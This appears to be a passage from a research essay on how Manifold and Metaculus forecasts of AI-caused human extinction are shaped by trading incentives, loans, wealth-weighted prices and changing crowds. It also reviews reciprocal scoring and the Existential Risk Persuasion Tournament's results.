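The cash prizes probably mattered less. They used a separate currency called sweepcash. In March 2025 Manifold still offered them on selected markets, but every question also had a mana market. By April 2026, Manifold's FAQ described mana as play money that can't be converted to cash.

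Changes to loans can alter people's trading within days, even if their opinions about the events stay the same. When the free daily loans stopped around New Year 2026, the trader with Ṁ121,000 began to demand an expected profit of 4% on each bet instead of 1.8% and looked for existing positions to sell. If sceptics responded by selling their NO shares in extinction markets, they would have pushed those prices up.

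The loans that returned in January 2026 were less useful for distant markets. Manifold limited borrowing on any one market to 5% of a trader's net worth and total borrowing to 100%. A loan against a 2100 market takes up some of that allowance for the rest of the century. One trader argued that this pushes people towards markets that resolve soon, where they can make a profit and borrow again.

Traders who want to borrow more can take a margin loan at 0.03% a day, or 11.57% a year with compounding. Someone who borrowed Ṁ86 to buy NO shares would owe more than Ṁ14 in interest by the end of the second year, and they could earn at most Ṁ14 by holding the shares to 2100.

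The 5% interest would have suited extinction markets better, because it rewarded people for holding either side. YES holders would have received interest before an extinction that would prevent them from collecting their winnings. Manifold removed the interest partly because users were creating fake markets to collect it.

### The same price for 2060 and 2150

In early 2025, Manifold's markets on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood at 12% or 13%. The table compares three of them with a 2030 market created by the user Martin Randall, and shows what a NO bet would have earned if held to the end.

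| Deadline | Price | Yearly return on NO | Price at which NO returns 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5% | 1.0% | 5% |
| 2060 | 12–13% | 0.4% | 29% |
| 2100 | 12–13% | 0.2% | 53% |
| 2150 | 12–13% | 0.1% | 71% |

Many traders probably bet according to their opinions and gave little thought to the return. If they had wanted the same return on every market, the prices would have risen steeply with the deadline. If they had cared only about being alive to collect, all the prices would have been close to zero.

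Taken literally, the prices imply almost no risk from AI between 2060 and 2150. They may reflect the belief, which some people hold, that AI will either destroy humanity fairly soon or not at all. Traders may also have had a single probability of AI doom in mind and used it for any distant date. Someone who expected serious danger after 2060 could have bought YES in the 2150 market, but could not have collected any winnings for being right.

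A commenter on a post by Kendiukhov, who created several markets on AI doom, called such markets "mana-weighted polls" and urged caution in interpreting them. There is a simple model in which a price is exactly that. Suppose a trader has wealth w and believes the probability is p. To maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, they put pw into YES and (1 − p)w into NO. At a price π they hold pw/π YES shares and (1 − p)w/(1 − π) NO shares. If the total numbers of YES and NO shares are equal, adding up over all traders gives

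π = Σpw / Σw,

which is the average belief weighted by wealth.

Nine traders with Ṁ1,000 each might believe 2%, while a tenth with Ṁ10,000 believes 25%. Their median is 2%, but the market price is 14%. The same ten people could therefore produce both the Metaculus forecast and the Manifold price. (The example is invented, and the model assumes that traders act as though they could collect on YES.)

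The price could also move without anyone changing their mind. If the rich trader lost half their mana on an election and rebalanced, the price in the model would fall to about 10%.

### Yudkowsky's market

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that extinction through AI is very likely, designed a market that gives people a reason to buy YES. It asks whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030, but it resolves N/A in 2027, three years before anyone could know the answer. The steps for a successful trader are as follows:

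1. In early 2025 they spend Ṁ130 on 1,000 YES shares at 13%.
2. In 2026 the price rises to 20% and they sell for Ṁ200, so their balance is Ṁ70 higher.
3. They bet the extra Ṁ70 on other markets and make Ṁ20.
4. In 2027 the market resolves N/A. Manifold undoes the trades and takes back the Ṁ70, but the trader keeps the Ṁ20.

A trader who loses mana on the market gets it back in 2027 but can't use it until then. The reward depends on the price at which people trade before 2027, not on whether extinction occurs. Someone who puts the risk at 1% still has reason to buy YES if they expect others to become more alarmed.

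The design therefore depends on some traders betting according to their own beliefs. If everyone only guessed what others would pay, any price could persist. The rewards also shrink as the end approaches, because a trader has less time to use a temporary profit. By October 2026, less than three months remained.

In early 2025, Yudkowsky's market stood at 13%, while Randall's stood at 5% for the same event and deadline. The direction of this gap is consistent with the markets' incentives. Holding NO to the end in Yudkowsky's market earns nothing. Randall's market resolves after the deadline, so it pays those who hold NO until then if humanity survives, while YES holders can't benefit from winning. Had Randall's market also stood at 13%, buying NO and holding it to resolution would have returned nearly 3% a year if humanity survived.

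The two markets may also have had different audiences. People who follow Yudkowsky and share his fears were more likely to find his market. They may have known more about AI than Randall's traders, or just repeated Yudkowsky's view.

Another Manifold market offers evidence that attention can distort these prices. The user jack asked whether humanity would go extinct before 2030 from any cause, and at one point the market's price was lower than that of Randall's market, which covered only AI. The prices were inconsistent, because extinction from any cause includes extinction from AI. Neither market used the N/A design, so it can't explain the inconsistency. jack wasn't surprised, and blamed poor incentives and the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific story more likely than the general event that includes it.

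Thin trading can also produce contradictions. In early 2025, a Manifold series on AI disasters before 2029 gave a 56% chance of at least 10,000 deaths but a 55% chance of at least 1,000, in markets with fewer than 15 traders each. Thin trading is a less convincing explanation for the eight-point gap between Yudkowsky's and Randall's markets if, as seems likely, those markets were much busier.

If both markets resolved on the outcome, someone would have closed the price gap for profit. They could buy NO in Yudkowsky's market for Ṁ87 and YES in Randall's for Ṁ5, paying Ṁ92 for shares that would return Ṁ100. But Yudkowsky's market only returns the Ṁ87, and the Ṁ5 is lost if humanity survives. If both prices instead met at 9% before 2027, the trader could sell each side for a profit of Ṁ4, but would have to give back the Ṁ4 from Yudkowsky's market.

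A price gap that began with different audiences could last for years because traders have so little to gain by closing it. Incentives and audience probably both contributed to the gap, but how much each mattered can't be determined from the two prices.

The 30% price from 2023 is harder to connect with either market because the essay that reports it doesn't name the market. If it was Randall's, the price had fallen by five sixths by early 2025. With a constant yearly risk, the passage of time would have lowered it only to about 24%. Manifold stopped its loans in between, which should have raised the price, so the change in lending can't explain the fall. Traders may have become less worried, or sceptics may have arrived with enough mana to correct the price.

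### Who can move the number

The two sites give newcomers influence in different ways, and they also treat people who stop visiting differently.

| | Metaculus | Manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Who can move the aggregate | anyone who forecasts or reaffirms | anyone who trades |
| What gives a newcomer influence | having the most recent forecast | having mana to spend |
| Limit on one person | one standing forecast | their balance and loans |
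| Someone who stops visiting | loses weight, and may lapse | their last trade stays in the price |
| Bots | excluded from the aggregate by default | can trade |

New users on Manifold start with Ṁ1,000. If a market's pool holds 86,000 YES and 14,000 NO shares, then under a simple pricing rule that keeps the product of the two holdings constant, a newcomer who spends their whole starting balance on YES raises the price from 14% to 15.7%. That rise is as large as the difference between the early 2025 and June 2026 prices for 2100. A sceptic would need about Ṁ5,700 to undo it.

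People can also earn mana by keeping up a daily streak, referring friends or creating popular markets. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* objects that the site rewards people for taking part as well as for predicting well. Defenders of the site replied that the most active traders with good records had far more mana than people who had created popular markets, so mana earned without predicting well wasn't distorting prices much.

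*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* says that a huge share of all mana sits unused, partly in the accounts of rich traders who have left the site. When a newcomer pushes up a price, a rich sceptic who has left isn't there to bet it back down, despite having the mana to do so.

The 2100 market has had more trading than most. Dillard's page shows total trading of 4.2 million, probably in mana, compared with 197,000 for the creator's next largest market. That volume makes it less likely that one careless newcomer set the price. But the average is more than Ṁ5,000 per trader, five times the starting balance, so a few traders with large balances could account for much of the activity.

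### Accuracy on questions that have resolved

Manifold reports that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. This measures calibration, or whether events priced at 30% happen about 30% of the time. It doesn't measure how well the prices separate events that happen from events that don't. If 14% of a set of events happen, a site could be perfectly calibrated by pricing each event at 14%.

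Calibration figures also can't be compared with the Metaculus Brier scores, which depend on how hard the questions were. A fair comparison would need forecasts on the same questions, taken at the same times. A former chief technology officer of Metaculus, writing in Asterisk (2026), examined thousands of resolved markets on the real-money sites Kalshi and Polymarket. He found that their questions overlapped too little with those on Manifold or Metaculus to compare the sites' accuracy.

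On the real-money sites, he found that heavier trading went with better accuracy in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of his sample, but found no statistically significant relationship in shorter ones. One reason he suggested was that a few people betting thousands of dollars each can create high volume without a large crowd. If the result carries over to play money, the volume in the 2100 market is slight evidence that its price is accurate, though a market that lasts 75 years is very different from one that lasts 90 days.

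More data won't help with extinction markets. Any that people live to see resolve must resolve NO, so the lowest price always scores best.

### What agreement between the sites would show

Looking at both sites can still be useful. Metaculus forecasters don't stake anything, and their aggregate depends heavily on recent forecasts. On Manifold, people bet play money, and the traders with the most of it have a large influence on the price. If the two numbers agreed, or rose together after the same news, the match would be hard to attribute to rules peculiar to either site.

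Agreement between the Metaculus and Manifold estimates adds less information the more the two crowds make the same mistakes. If both estimates have errors of the same typical size, with correlation ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + ρ)/2 times that of one estimate alone. Averaging two independent estimates therefore halves the variance, while a correlation of 0.8 limits the reduction to a tenth.

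The crowds on Metaculus and Manifold are not independent. jack's extinction market borrowed its definition of a human from Metaculus. When another user objected to a 14% forecast, jack defended it by multiplying five Metaculus forecasts:

- a 50% chance of weak AGI by the beginning of 2027
- a 48% chance of superintelligence within three years of that
- a 50% chance that the transition to superintelligence goes badly
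- a 75% chance that an AI catastrophe kills at least 95% of people
- a 40% chance that such a collapse ends in extinction

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives 3.6%. The user jack thought the real figure should be much higher because the steps are correlated, but also noted that the Metaculus forecast for extinction from any cause by 2100 was only 1.4%. A trader who bets after reading an argument like this brings Metaculus opinions into the Manifold price, including any change caused by new forecasters on Metaculus. The two charts could then move together even if only the Metaculus crowd had changed.

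Manifold's 14% implies odds about eight times those implied by the 2% on lbiii's question, so copying can't have been complete. A difference this large must come from who takes part, how much mana they have or what they stand to gain.

The forecasts on the two sites also moved differently. From early 2025 to that autumn, the chance of near extinction through AI implied by the three Metaculus forecasts fell from about 6.6% to 2.9%. The Manifold price for 2100 was 12% or 13% in early 2025 and 14% in June 2026. If forecasters everywhere had become much less worried, the Manifold price should have fallen too, so the difference is mild evidence that the fall on Metaculus was partly due to its own crowd. The evidence is only mild because a trader who decided in 2025 that the risk had halved had very little to gain by pushing the Manifold price down.

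## Tests that can separate the explanations

### Following the same forecasters

Metaculus already has the data to separate incumbents from entrants. It has to store each forecast with its author and date in order to score people, and Hoga and Lehmann used individual records from the site to study impatience. With such records for a risk question, an analyst could recalculate the aggregate as though nobody had joined after ChatGPT came out:

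1. List everyone with a forecast standing on 31 October 2022, a month before the release.
2. For each later date, take the latest forecast from each person on the list and find the median, counting everyone equally.
3. Repeat the calculation with the extra weight that Metaculus gives to recent forecasts.
4. Plot both lines against the public Community Prediction.

If the fixed group's line rises with the public line, existing forecasters raised their forecasts, but if only the public line rises, the change came from new forecasters. The gap between the two fixed-group lines would show how much the result depends on the order in which people returned to the page.

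The main difficulty is forecasters who never came back. Suppose 100 incumbents forecast 5% in 2022, and by 2024 only 20 have returned, all now forecasting 10%. The median is still 5% for the whole group but 10% for those who returned. The other 80 may have changed their minds without updating their forecasts, or they may have stayed away because they saw nothing to change. An analyst would have to plot both medians and treat them as rough limits.

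The near-extinction forecast fell from 68% after October 2024. Testing the explanations for that fall would require a second group with its own starting date, the 226 people who were forecasting on the question at the time.

Individual records would also remove a weakness in the combined estimates from the Ragnarök questions. Multiplying three medians can give a probability that nobody believes, as with these three invented forecasters:

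| | Any catastrophe | AI as the cause | Near extinction | Own product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80% | 50% | 4% |
| B | 40% | 10% | 50% | 2% |
| C | 40% | 80% | 5% | 1.6% |
| Median | 40% | 80% | 50% | 2% |

The product of the first three medians is 16%, four times the most worried forecaster's own estimate. With individual records, an analyst could instead multiply each person's three forecasts and track the median product over time. This would include only people who had answered all three questions, so the group might be small.

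Nobody seems to have published either analysis for a risk question. Even then, following the same forecasters over time wouldn't show why they revised. Their forecasts would rise whether they were responding to new evidence or trying to draw attention to AI risk.

The closest thing to a result comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 contest, which stopped taking forecasts a month before ChatGPT's release. Scott Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that the institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, and that they mostly kept their forecasts. The Metaculus estimate for an AI catastrophe, by contrast, more than doubled between the summers of 2022 and 2023. One would expect this difference between a fixed group and an open crowd if the crowd's membership had changed rather than people's opinions.

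This evidence is thin, because Alexander gives no figures and the participants were few and unlike the typical Metaculus user. According to Alexander, most of them already expected AGI by 2100 and disagreed mainly about whether it would cause a catastrophe. The news since 2022 was mostly that AGI might come sooner, so they may also have had less reason to revise their forecasts. The skill-weighted Metaculus series, in which newcomers had little influence, also doubled over roughly the same months.

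In one documented case, Alexander lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction through AI from 33% to between 20% and 25% after reading the tournament's results.

Fixed groups also lose members, which can change the median forecast even if nobody revises their own. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out of the tournament. For the 21 AI experts who answered a follow-up survey, the median tournament forecast for extinction through AI was 2%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts.

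Most other repeated forecasts from the same people concern the date of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel about AI progress, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives this century. Those results can't show whether the panel has become more or less worried about a catastrophe.

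### Paying forecasters before the outcome is known

If weak incentives distort forecasts about 2100, rewarding forecasters sooner should change their forecasts. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 ways to reward answers that nobody can check in time.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed one of the simpler methods:

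1. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate.
2. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other group.
3. Once everyone has answered, the organiser finds the median of each group.
4. Forecasters earn more the closer they came to the other group's median.

The organiser can pay forecasters within days, and the payment doesn't depend on whether humanity survives to 2100. Forecasters still have a reason to look for the truth because, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, if each team expects the others to strive for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to choose.

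Forecasters rewarded for matching each other could also settle on a well-researched answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same number, whichever it is. But if Anna always does the modelling, the others know that somebody will, and everyone who does it reaches the same answer, then Bob and Charlie can win only by doing it too.

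Their mathematical model allows for people who care about the truth as well as the prize. If α is how much a forecaster cares about being right and π is the size of the prize for matching the others, the best forecast is

f = (α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π).

When everyone's information is unbiased, a forecaster's best guess about the others' forecasts is the same as their best guess about the truth, so they should report it honestly. A forecaster who thinks the others are wrong should report a number between their own estimate and the one they expect from the others. With α at 1 and π at 3, a person who believes 10% but expects the others to say 2% does best by reporting 4%. Karger and colleagues reply that nobody should expect bias from forecasters with strong records. That is harder to accept for AI risk, because well-qualified groups disagree by large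 factors.

If all the forecasters have read the same misleading report, their forecasts will agree and they will all earn the full prize. The prize depends only on the distance between forecasts, so it can't correct an error that everyone shares.

Rewarding people for matching others can also discourage them from using private knowledge. In Lehmann's example, two players earn points when they label a picture with the same word. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. To counter this, Karger and colleagues propose large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

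### How reciprocal scoring performed

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants (after exclusions) to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, the oil price and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned the participants to three groups and added 17 superforecasters for comparison. The error scores below are in standard deviations from the control group's average, and lower is better.

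| Group | People | Who won the $100 bonuses | Median error score | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | five people drawn at random | −0.34 | 37 |
| Proper scoring | 423 | the five closest to the true outcomes | −0.53 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | the five closest to a superforecaster panel | −0.52 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | the five closest to the true outcomes (amount not stated) | −0.87 | 135 |

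Reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against the truth (p = 0.40 for the difference) and better than no incentive (p = 0.001). On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts instead of only the middle one, it did slightly worse than scoring against the truth (p = 0.03) but still better than no incentive. The advantage over no incentive appeared when the ten questions were combined, but on most individual questions it was too small to distinguish from chance.

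The experiment also gives a rough estimate of how much incentives matter. Paying for accuracy improved the median score by about 0.19, while the superforecasters beat the paid participants by another 0.34. Who made the forecasts seems to have mattered more than whether they were paid to be accurate. But the superforecasters also spent three times as long on the task, and the questions resolved within a few weeks. Incentives could matter more when the work is harder.

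Lehmann points out that the experiment didn't test reciprocal scoring in its full form, because the participants predicted the forecasts of a separate panel of superforecasters, not each other's. They may have assumed that the panel would be close to the truth. If so, trying to match it was much the same as trying to be right. There is no panel on AI risk that both sides trust in this way.

In a second study, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters each predicted how many Americans would die of Covid, first on the existing course and then under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Some rankings fit later research, such as the low one for banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but others fit less well. The forecasters ranked a three-week stay-at-home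 order as the best single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

The teams agreed on the policies but greatly underestimated the death toll. Their pooled median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. Karger and colleagues also asked participants whether they had reported their true beliefs. Of the 19 who completed the survey, 12 said they always had, and 7 said they sometimes reported something else, with an average difference of 15%.

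Lehmann judges the evidence for the whole family of methods too sparse and weak to recommend them yet. Most are hard to explain to participants, and an incentive can't work if people don't understand it. The review does include an encouraging result from a 2025 study of low-probability events by Atanasov and colleagues, in which scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts improved accuracy about as much as scoring them against the outcome.

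### The tournament that tried both rewards and argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for forecasts up to the end of the century. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, where they exchanged arguments and could revise their forecasts. For years after 2030, they also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned rewards for getting those predictions right.

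| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Any global catastrophe | 9% | 20% |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction through AI | 0.38% | 3% |

After four months, the experts' median forecast was still nearly six times the superforecasters' for an AI catastrophe and about eight times theirs for extinction through AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

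If people disagreed about AI risk only because nobody paid them to think carefully, then giving them money, time and good opponents should have narrowed the disagreement. The tournament provided all three, and the disagreement remained. The Bob and Charlie example relied on the assumption that everyone who does the work reaches the same answer, which evidently didn't hold in the tournament.

However, the tournament doesn't show that incentives have no effect, because the reciprocal reward applied to predictions about others and gave nobody a direct reason to change their own forecast. An expert could correctly predict that superforecasters would say 0.4%, collect the reward, and leave their own forecast at 3%. If the organisers had paid everyone to match a single panel, the two groups would probably have moved closer together, but this might have shown only that people were following the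 payments.

Some participants doubted how much work everyone did, and several complained afterwards of hasty notes and slow replies. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the discussion was spread over too many questions. Many of his colleagues suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

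The composition of the two groups probably also contributed to the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI risk is common in that movement. Disagreement over the date of AGI explains less. When the organisers asked participants to assume AGI by 2070, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 was still 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts.

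Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every kind of risk. This is weak evidence that low estimates are more accurate, because the superforecasters' advantage in predicting others' forecasts came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it, but this is little evidence of whether they misjudged AI itself.

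To find out whether weak incentives affect a trend, researchers would have to randomly assign forecasters to a reciprocal reward or no reward, then ask them the same long-range question repeatedly over several years. If both groups' forecasts rose together, the missing reward couldn't explain the rise, even if one group's forecasts were always higher. The tournament had no unrewarded group and took its last forecasts in October 2022.

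Newer proposals combine several kinds of early reward. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a global platform that would score forecasts up to 2050 in stages, using early indicators, comparisons with other forecasters, and changes in the aggregate forecast. The platform would label these scores as provisional and keep them separate from scores based on facts. Each method has a drawback. Early indicators, for example, help only if people agree on what they indicate, and the two sides of the AI debate often don't.

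Paying people according to later changes in the aggregate (marking to market) would bring back the problem of changing crowds. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 3% but expects hundreds of worried newcomers to join for a contest and push the aggregate to 8%. The forecaster would earn the most by entering 8% now, although nothing about the risk has changed.

### Questions that resolve within a few years

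The tournament also included shorter-term questions so that researchers could check whether people who forecast the near future accurately hold particular views about 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best and worst groups of participants, a difference that could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse. But individual participants failed to beat either of two simple rules, assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved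 accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred. The table shows the probabilities they gave to AI systems' actual results on three standard tests, and to a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
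| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts came closer on all four, but perhaps only because they expected faster change in general. If so, their accuracy here is little reason to trust their higher estimates of AI risk. Experts also expected more progress in climate technology, and there it made them less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual price of $7.50.

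The Olympiad result needs some care, because the question was about the year AI would win gold. If no system had won by 2025, the question would still be open and nobody would have lost points for expecting a win too soon.

Across all 38 questions, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of the main risks for 2100. The most accurate quarter were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. Short-run scores therefore can't yet show which side is right about AI risk.

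In the tournament, people with better short-run scores weren't more worried. This makes it somewhat less likely that the skill-weighted Metaculus series rose because worried forecasters gained weight from their records on other subjects. However, the tournament participants were different people, and 38 questions are a small sample for ranking forecasters.

Participants who disagreed most about extinction from AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views as the risk of embarrassment falls, which is a version of the weak-incentive explanation. This would explain a stable disagreement better than it would explain a rise or fall in the forecasts. The same pattern could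 come from an honest disagreement about what happens after AGI arrives, since indicators for the next few years have little bearing on that question.

There is little direct evidence on forecast accuracy beyond a few years, though it is natural to expect accuracy to fall as the horizon lengthens. Karger and colleagues' Covid study is a small example in which the same people forecast two years at once. Deaths in 2020 were about 35% higher than their median forecast. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, and the country had recorded nearly three times that number by the end of September. A single pandemic can't establish a rule, though, and the second year may simply have been harder to predict.

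Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that better forecasting methods would be worth having even if they helped only with the next one to five years. The tournament's organisers plan to compare accuracy on questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050, so a proper test of long-range accuracy is decades away.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. If someone now trusts the two groups equally on this question, a Yes would raise their trust in the experts from 50% to 90%. A No would raise their trust in the superforecasters only to 52%, because both groups thought a No was likely. Neither answer would be strong evidence about the chance of catastrophe once AGI exists.

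Metaculus data could allow a more useful comparison sooner, because many users forecast on both short-range and long-range AI questions. An analyst could check whether people who raised their risk forecasts in a given month also changed their forecasts on AI questions due to resolve within a year, where a careless answer soon hurts their score. If they changed both, a sincere change of mind would be the most likely explanation. If they revised only the forecast for 2100, it would be harder to rule out that they were following fashion or wanted to send a message.
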